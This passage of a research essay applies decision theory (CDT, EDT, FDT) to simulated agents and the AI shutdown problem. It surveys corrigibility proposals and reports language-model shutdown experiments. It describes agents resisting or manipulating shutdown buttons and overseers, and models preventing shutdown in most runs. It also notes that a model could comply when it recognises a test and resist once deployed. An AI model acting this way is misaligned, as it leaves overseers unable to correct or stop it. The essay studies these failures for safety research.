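*Lucky Omega Problem*, an online post, describes a case in which CDT with self-locating beliefs seems to depart from the best policy. A programmer submits a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against a program drawn at random. The submitted program is told truthfully whether the two are identical, while the random program is always told that they are. A program told that they are identical is therefore almost certainly the random one. The programmer benefits if the random program cooperates, so a CDT agent working for the programmer cooperates. Yet the programmer would have done best to submit a program that never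 cooperates. The post conjectures that the case breaks some assumption behind the known theorems. That assumption may be that a change of policy carries over to everything that depends on it, as it does in Cooper and colleagues' models. In this case, submitting a different program doesn't change what the random program does.

### A thousand copies

An agent can't decide what to do just from knowing that it is probably simulated. *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, another online post, describes a person who can press "sim" or "not sim". If she presses "sim", a computer creates 1,000 simulated copies of her, each facing what looks like the same choice. The original gets 1 for "sim" and 0.9 for "not sim". A copy gets 0.2 for "sim" and 0.1 for "not sim", and its choice creates no further copies. The original and the copies care only about their own payoffs, and they all choose alike.

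Whether the agent is the original or a copy, pressing "sim" gets it 0.1 more, so a CDT agent presses it. But if it presses "sim", it has one chance in 1,001 of being the original, and its expected payoff is (1 + 1,000 × 0.2)/1,001, or about 0.20. If it presses "not sim", there are no copies, so it must be the original and gets 0.9. An EDT agent therefore presses "not sim". Halfers and thirders agree on these numbers, because each choice determines how many agents there are.

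One commenter argues that the agent should still press "sim" if being the same person requires physical continuity. On this view, creating the copies lowers her expected payoff only by making her unsure who she is, much as erasing the evidence for global warming would make a catastrophe seem less likely without changing its probability. This seems right for the original. She gets 1 if she presses "sim" and 0.9 if she doesn't, and the copies take nothing from her. The average payoff falls only because it then includes the copies, who wouldn't otherwise have existed. Giving up 0.1 to avoid that lower average resembles John's red light, where an EDT agent pays to make its own evidence less alarming.

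Another commenter replies that the argument for "sim" is the same as the argument for taking both of Newcomb's boxes, since each appeals to an advantage that holds whatever the facts are. But people who take both boxes end up poorer than people who take one, while an original who presses "sim" ends up richer than one who doesn't. One commenter asks what the agent should do if the copies suffered a horrible punishment instead of getting a small reward. Pressing "sim" could still be better for each agent individually, yet anyone who pressed it would have to expect the punishment. This makes the case against pressing stronger, though an original who cares only about herself still loses nothing by it.

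The answer also changes if the agents share a goal and their payoffs add up. Pressing "sim" then gives a total of 201, compared with 0.9. In the deployment case, the simulated agent's choice determines whether the real agent runs, so a simulated agent that cares about this has a reason to comply. In the thousand-copies game, the copies' choices affect only the copies.

### Whether the simulated agent cares, can tell or is conscious

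A simulated agent that cares only about itself gains nothing when the developer switches on the real agent. If the simulation ends after the test either way, its choice doesn't affect its own payoff, so the agent decides as if it were real. A CDT agent then resists in the deployment case, however large q is. The simulation resists too, so the developer never runs the real agent. Newcomb's problem raises the same issue. Neal's participants care only about the money they receive, so a simulated participant has no reason to take one box unless she counts the real participant's winnings as her own.

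How serious this is depends on how the agent's goals refer to itself. A commenter on the thousand-copies game imagines somebody who wants to be king of the universe and is about to enter a copying machine. If her goal is phrased in terms of "I", her copy will want to be king itself. She is more likely to become king if she changes the goal to name her, so that the copy works for her. An agent that wants a task finished, no matter who finishes it, has the same preference whether it is real or simulated, so the argument for complying applies to it.

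The agent may also be able to tell whether it is real or simulated. If it knows it is real, its q is 0, so under CDT it resists. If it knows it is the simulation, it complies so that the real agent gets switched on. Together they get 100, and the developer's prediction is wrong. A developer that relies on simulation therefore has to hide every difference the agent might notice.

Even a trivial difference can undo the argument. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear shoes of different colours. Each twin can see that she isn't the other, so CDT again recommends defection, even though the shoes don't affect how either twin reasons. Cooper and colleagues therefore let an agent give credence to being something whose observations differ from its own. This saves the result but weakens its original justification, that the agent couldn't tell where it was. It also brings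 the view closer to FDT, but they point out that an agent in their simulation models influences either the prediction or the physical act, without knowing which, while an FDT agent treats its output as settling both.

The last objection is that a simulation may not be conscious. Neal's argument assumes functionalism, the view that anything that works the same way as a conscious mind is also conscious. Someone who rejects functionalism might say, "I am having experiences, so I am not the simulation," and set q to 0.

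Even if that is true, it makes a poor rule for choosing. An accurate simulation of this agent would go through the same steps, including the one corresponding to "I am having experiences", and would also resist. The developer would then forecast resistance and leave the real agent switched off. An FDT agent can take this into account without asking whether the simulation feels anything, because it cares only that the simulation runs the same decision procedure. A CDT agent that is sure it is real can't do this, because it treats the forecast as fixed and compares 60 with 100.

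## Shutdown buttons when people and machine anticipate each other

In the deployment case, a developer decides whether to run an agent by forecasting how it will respond to a shutdown request. People who supervise a running machine make similar forecasts, and may press its shutdown button because of what they expect it to do next. A capable machine can anticipate when they will press it. Research on shutdown buttons examines what preferences the machine would need to leave that decision to them.

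Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, pose the shutdown problem in a model with three steps. The agent acts, people press the button or don't, and the agent sees which and acts again. The programmers have one utility function, U_N, for the agent's normal work and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine them into a single function that meets five demands:

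1. The agent shuts down if people press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds subsystems and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it maximises U_N.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) reduces the requirements to three. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently.

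In the 2015 model, the probability that people press the shutdown button depends only on the agent's first action. They can react to what the agent has done, but not to a forecast of how it will respond to the press.

### Why an agent would interfere with the button

The programmers could use U_N if nobody presses the button and give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10, and people press with probability 0.5. The agent can lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, but doing either reduces the value of its work to 9. If the reward is 4, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 7, and preventing a press has an expected value of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5. If the reward is 12, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 11, and causing a press has an expected value of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.7.

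The agent leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. If interfering reduced the agent's utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the range would shrink to between about 9.78 and 10.03. Soares and colleagues prove that too low or too high a reward gives the agent a reason to interfere, and note that there is less room for error when interfering reduces utility by less.

Thornley's first theorem covers agents that don't maximise a utility function. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates it as his Theorem 1. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Each act changes only the probability of a press, and not what would follow with or without one. A lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability for each. The theorem has six conditions:

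1. **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else it could choose.
2. **Backward Induction:** it predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and evaluates its present acts accordingly.
3. **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** it is indifferent between futures that differ only in which of the three acts it chose.
4. **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** it doesn't care about shifts of probability between lotteries it is indifferent between.
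5. **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
6. **Better Chances:** it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what happens without a press, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one. Thorstad's version of the sixth condition requires only that the agent like the higher chance at least as much as the lower one. An agent could satisfy that and still be indifferent to the button, so the theorem needs Thornley's stricter wording.

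Thornley also proves that useful agents will rarely be indifferent about when they shut down. His second theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it regards any two lotteries as equally good unless it prefers one of them. Suppose a research agent ranks six short futures by how many facts it discovers, from 0 to 5, and does the same for six long futures. It can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs of a short future and a long one. By his third theorem, a more patient agent will give up more now to control the button later.

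The first theorem applies when trying to prevent a press makes one less likely. If people anticipate the attempt, whether it does so depends on how the agent reasons. Suppose people forecast whether the agent will interfere with the button, and are right 95% of the time. They reach for the button with probability 0.9 if they forecast interference and 0.2 if they don't, and interference blocks half of attempted presses. People then succeed in pressing the button in 23.5% of cases where the agent leaves it alone and about 43% of cases where it interferes. An EDT agent that wants to keep running therefore leaves the button alone, as does an FDT agent if the people modelled its decision procedure. A CDT agent with the same goal treats the forecast as fixed, so it interferes to halve the chance of a press.

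Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down, which could change what an agent prefers. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The request is evidence that people foresee a bad outcome, so an agent that cares about the outcome may now want to stop. An agent that cares about people's wishes also won't be indifferent between obeying and interfering, which violates the third condition.

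In this objection, the request serves as a warning of harm, whereas in the deployment case it showed that the developer expected compliance. But the warning gives an agent no reason to stop if it doesn't care about the harm. Thorstad accepts that someone could defend the theorem's importance by assuming such an agent, and asks for an argument that developers are likely to build one.

### Indifference, and news about the button

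Soares and colleagues examine a technique from the researcher Stuart Armstrong called utility indifference, which adjusts the reward for shutting down to match what the agent would otherwise expect. If a is the agent's first act, then:

U = U_N if nobody presses, and U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

E stands for expected value. The first term of f(a) compensates the agent for the work it would have expected to do without a press. The second term cancels the value it expects from U_S. The agent therefore values each act at E[U_N | no press; a], however likely a press is. In the earlier example, it values normal work at 10 and either kind of interference at 9, so it leaves the button alone.

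The same adjustment removes any reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working. If the agent writes software for heavy machinery, it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop when the button is pressed. Even if U_S heavily penalizes runaway machinery, f(a) cancels the penalty, so the agent fails the fourth demand.

The agent can also manage the news by tying the button to an event it doesn't control. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a fair coin is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. It values building the arm at 10 because, given that the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads. It would therefore give up almost 5 to build the arm, even though the coin would still land tails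 half the time.

Soares and colleagues compare this with the news management that Lewis criticised in EDT. The resemblance is only partial. An ordinary EDT agent that wanted heads wouldn't build the arm, because having an arm is no evidence about the coin. This agent wants the arm because its utility function compensates it for a button press according to how well things go without one.

If people can forecast failure, an agent that values plans conditional on no press can favor a reckless one even without an arm to reach the button. Suppose a safe plan is worth 6 and never leads to a press. A gamble is worth 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and people foresee 95% of its failures and press the button in those cases. Given no press, the gamble has a 0.1/0.145, or about 69%, chance of having succeeded. The agent therefore values it at about 6.9 and chooses it over the safe plan,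 although it fails 90% of the time. The better people are at foreseeing the gamble's failures, the more the agent values it, up to 10 if they foresee every failure.

An agent that can't reach its shutdown button could get people to press it by committing to do damage whenever the agent receives bad news. If the agent expected people to press the button after news it considered good, it would have a reason to change how they respond. Soares and colleagues discuss both possibilities, which require the agent to anticipate its supervisors.

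### Setting the button from outside

Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might prevent this. The agent would use Pearl's "do" operator to suppose that something outside the situation sets the button, and would value each act at E[U_N | do(no press); a]. The agent learns nothing about the coin from a button set this way. Building the arm is then worth 5 minus its cost, so the agent watches. The gamble is worth 1 and the safe plan 6.

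A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* mentions an earlier version of this repair by Jessica Taylor. Taylor's design uses a three-sided die, X. It lands on a with a very small probability ε, on b with the same probability, and on a blank side otherwise. If it lands on a, a hidden mechanism keeps the button up. If it lands on b, the mechanism pushes the button down. If it lands on the blank side, the button responds normally to people. The agent can see the button but not the die, and its utility function is:

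U = q[X = a]U_a + (1 − q)[X = b]U_b

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. U_a is the normal goal, U_b is the shutdown goal, and q is a weight between 0 and 1. The expected value is roughly:

ε(q × E[U_a | do(no press)] + (1 − q) × E[U_b | do(press)])

Nothing that happens after a blank roll affects the agent's utility, so it plans only for the two rare results. In those cases nobody's efforts can move the button, so the agent has no reason to push it or protect it. Until it sees whether the button goes down, it gathers resources and puts off important decisions. If the button stays up, only result a matters, so the agent pursues U_a. If the button goes down, it pursues U_b.

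Taylor derives two failures. The first is that the agent accepts bad bets, because it acts as if people's efforts had nothing to do with the button's position. Suppose q is one half and a stake counts equally under both goals. Someone offers the agent a bet in which it wins 4 if the button's position differs from what people tried to do and loses 3 if it matches. The agent plans as if a match had probability one half, so it values the bet at 0.5 and accepts. But the die nearly always lands on the blank side and the button works, so the agent loses 3 almost every time.

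The second failure is that the agent has an incentive to stop people from resisting after the button fails. People who push a stuck button may attack the agent by other means, such as the bombs in Taylor's example. Suppose this would happen in 30% of the cases where the die lands on a, and would reduce the agent's payoff from 100 to 0. The agent can manipulate people into doing nothing when the button fails, which reduces its payoff by 5. This raises its expected payoff in those cases from 70 to 95, so it manipulates them. People could promise not to use other means, but Taylor considers that solution brittle and unrealistic.

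Both failures happen because the agent ignores the blank side, by far the most likely result. It is indifferent to whether people push the button but still anticipates what they will do if pushing doesn't work.

### Two subagents and a simulated button

Wentworth and Lorell divide the agent into two subagents that must agree on every act. If they disagree, the agent takes a default action. The first subagent pursues the normal goal and acts as if the button will certainly stay up. The second pursues the shutdown goal and acts as if the button will certainly go down. Each is therefore willing to promise the other full control if the button ends up in the position it has ruled out. Before then, the second can veto a successor that could never shut down, which addresses the requirement that utility indifference fails to meet.

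Wentworth and Lorell are least sure of their claim that the subagents won't manipulate the button. A commenter offers a counterexample with three equally likely scenarios. People press the button in the first and don't in the second, and both subagents get 0 in either case. In the third, the agent controls the button, the first subagent gets 6 and the second gets −6. The subagents must agree in advance what to do with the button in the third.

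| Plan if the agent controls the button | First subagent, given no press | Second subagent, given a press | First subagent, do(no press) | Second subagent, do(press) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press it | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Leave it up | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

If the subagents use conditional probabilities, each gains 3 by leaving the button up, so they agree to manipulate it. Each has moved the third scenario to where it raises that subagent's average. If they use the "do" operator, neither plan changes anything for them. The commenter accepted this reply but found other problems. The button's position matters a great deal to the subagents, and none of their plans depend on people being able to reach it, so they might lock it in a vault.

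*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* also inherits the problem of bad bets, and its shutdown subagent will veto everything unless some act serves the shutdown goal better than the default. In the discussion, the reply to a question about news management concedes that the proposal probably fails in Newcomb-like problems in the usual ways causal decision theories do. The reply suggests an FDT-style repair in which each subagent would set every simulated instance of the button as well as the real one.

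The first subagent may need to set the simulated button as well as the real one. Suppose people simulate the machine and themselves before running it. If the simulated people press the button, the real machine gets fewer resources, and its normal goal is worth 50 instead of 100. They press with probability 0.6, or 0.1 if the machine manipulates them, which lowers the value by 5. An FDT-style first subagent that sets only the real button values good behaviour at 70 and manipulation at 90, so it favours manipulating people both in the simulation and in reality. If it also sets the simulated button, good behaviour is worth 100 and manipulation 95, so it has no reason to manipulate anyone. A causal subagent that is sure it is real doesn't need to set the simulated button here, because it thinks the simulation is over.

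The repair has a drawback: a well-behaved machine will now expect 100 when it will get 70 on average, so it will accept bad bets about its own resources. The suggestion also does not specify which buttons to set. People might simulate the machine once with a press and once without, and setting every button the same way describes neither test correctly. If they forecast its behaviour from past records, there is no simulated button to set. The reply gives no formula, so it is also unclear how the subagents would bargain once their choices affect simulations of both of them.

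### Ignoring how long one will run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving agents incomplete preferences. The agent would have preferences between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but not between futures in which it runs for different lengths of time. With some further conditions, the agent becomes neutral, meaning that it won't sacrifice anything it values to change the probabilities of running for different lengths of time.

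In his example, an agent that makes paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it. If it allows shutdown, it has a 0.9 chance of a short run, in which it makes one paperclip, and a 0.1 chance of a long run, in which it makes three. If it resists, it has a 0.1 chance of a short run, in which it makes none, and a 0.9 chance of a long run, in which it makes two. Resisting yields more paperclips on average, 1.8 compared with 1.2. But the neutral agent compares the options separately for each run length, and it allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip in both cases.

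Nobody forecasts the agent's choice in this example, and adding a forecast that affects only how long the agent runs would make no difference. Suppose that in the deployment case, the extra 40 from resisting comes only from running longer, and resisting has some small downside. A neutral agent then complies once the request arrives, however it reasons about predictors.

A forecast can change a neutral agent's choice if it affects what the agent gets at each length of life. Suppose people who expect resistance try to appease the paperclip agent with two extra paperclips, and their forecasts have reliability 0.95 at either length. For an EDT agent, resisting is worth 1.9 paperclips if its life is short and 3.9 if it is long, while allowing shutdown is worth 1.1 and 3.1. The neutral EDT agent therefore resists, as does an FDT agent if the people modelled its decision procedure. A neutral CDT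 agent treats the gift as already settled and still allows shutdown. Causal reasoning therefore favours allowing shutdown here, although it favoured interfering in the earlier case, where people reached for the button when they expected interference.

Thornley also assumes that a competent agent gives every possible length some probability, whichever act it considers. This assumption can fail when the predictor is perfect. If a developer never runs an agent that would resist, then before learning the forecast, the agent must think that resisting guarantees a length of zero and that complying guarantees a longer one. It would have no preference between the two, which by Thornley's definition means it would choose at random.

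Thorstad compares such agents to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he would be better off not paying his taxes. Thornley had already considered a similar objection in his 2025 paper. He argued that such reasoning fails when a person prefers the outcomes that paying makes more likely, as with the extortionist and the windshield. His agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life. This answers the charge of bad reasoning, but the agent's users may still prefer the longer life. Thorstad describes an agent that collects coins on a grid and can extend its run from two steps to five. A neutral agent still picks the short run half the time, however many coins it could collect in the long one.

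### Scoring acts as if the agent could refuse

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) changes the agent's goal instead. The agent can refuse a shutdown or a change of goal without penalty. The transformation estimates how much each act would achieve under the original goal if the agent refused, and gives the agent that amount as an immediate reward, plus a small bonus if it accepts. The agent cares only about this immediate reward.

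Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to an agent, unplugging the off-switch first lowers that value by 1, and people will ask the agent to stop. Under the original goal, the agent does best by carrying on and refusing, which is worth 10. The new goal adds a bonus of 0.5 for accepting the request. Carrying on is then worth 10 if the agent refuses and 10.5 if it accepts, while unplugging the switch first is worth 9 if it refuses and 9.5 if it accepts. The agent therefore carries on with the task, leaves the switch alone and stops when asked.

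Hudson proves that the new goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates, and that performance doesn't suffer before an update arrives. The second result requires what he calls Condition 1, that what happens after an act doesn't depend on which goal the agent has, except that the chance of the goal staying the same may. A developer who forecasts whether an agent will accept shutdown and treats the agent accordingly breaks this condition, because the two goals lead to the same act but to different responses to shutdown.

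Hudson expects that violations will usually favour the new goal, since people are more willing to cooperate with an agent they can correct. The deployment case supports this, because agents that comply do much better there on average than agents that resist. But a saboteur who targets only agents that accept shutdown would violate the condition in the other direction. Hudson leaves such cases to future work and cites research on reinforcement learning in Newcomb-like environments. Of the two 2025 proposals, only his has an explicit condition restricting prediction.

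### What language models choose

A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that gives language models a Newcomb-like problem with an option to quit or shut down. Researchers have tested Newcomb-like problems and options to quit or shut down separately.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems to measure how similarly two models answer. One question is about a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies. Another is whether Alice, who is about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, should buy a sleep mask to avoid seeing the contents. Two models answering at random would agree about 34.1% of the time. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 dataset of questions on such problems by Oesterheld, Cooper and others.

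Shutdown experiments test whether models stop, but nothing in them depends on a prediction of the model's choice. Thorstad discusses one in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. GPT-5, Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply.

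*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests how seven models respond to shutdown requests inserted into recordings of AI agents at work. The recordings came from software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and real developers' conversations (SWE-chat). Each model received six kinds of request at ten positions in each of 50 recordings per source, for 63,000 tests in total. The models could check whether a request came from their authorised operator. The table gives the percentage of tests in which each model failed to comply.

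| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Failing to comply doesn't always mean a model would rather keep running. In 38.6% of the non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, the model described the request as suspicious. When Biyani and colleagues ran similar tests in which the model couldn't check requests, Fable 5's non-compliance rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 0% to 23%. But on SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender doesn't explain every case.

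None of the six requests mentions a prediction, so the results can't show whether a model reasons like an EDT, CDT or FDT agent. But Biyani and colleagues want developers to use such tests to screen agents before deployment. A developer who did so would be running the model to predict what the same model will do later, much as in the simulated version of the deployment case. These predictions would be less reliable if the agent was tested on one kind of work and deployed on another. Someone who tested Qwen only on software repairs would expect it to disobey about one request in a hundred, but it disobeyed more than one in nine on command-line tasks.

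The forecasts would also be less reliable if a model could recognise the test, since it could comply during the test and resist once deployed. Biyani and colleagues asked outside judges how much the tests looked like evaluations. The judges found tests built from real developers' conversations significantly harder to recognise as evaluations than tests built from benchmarks.
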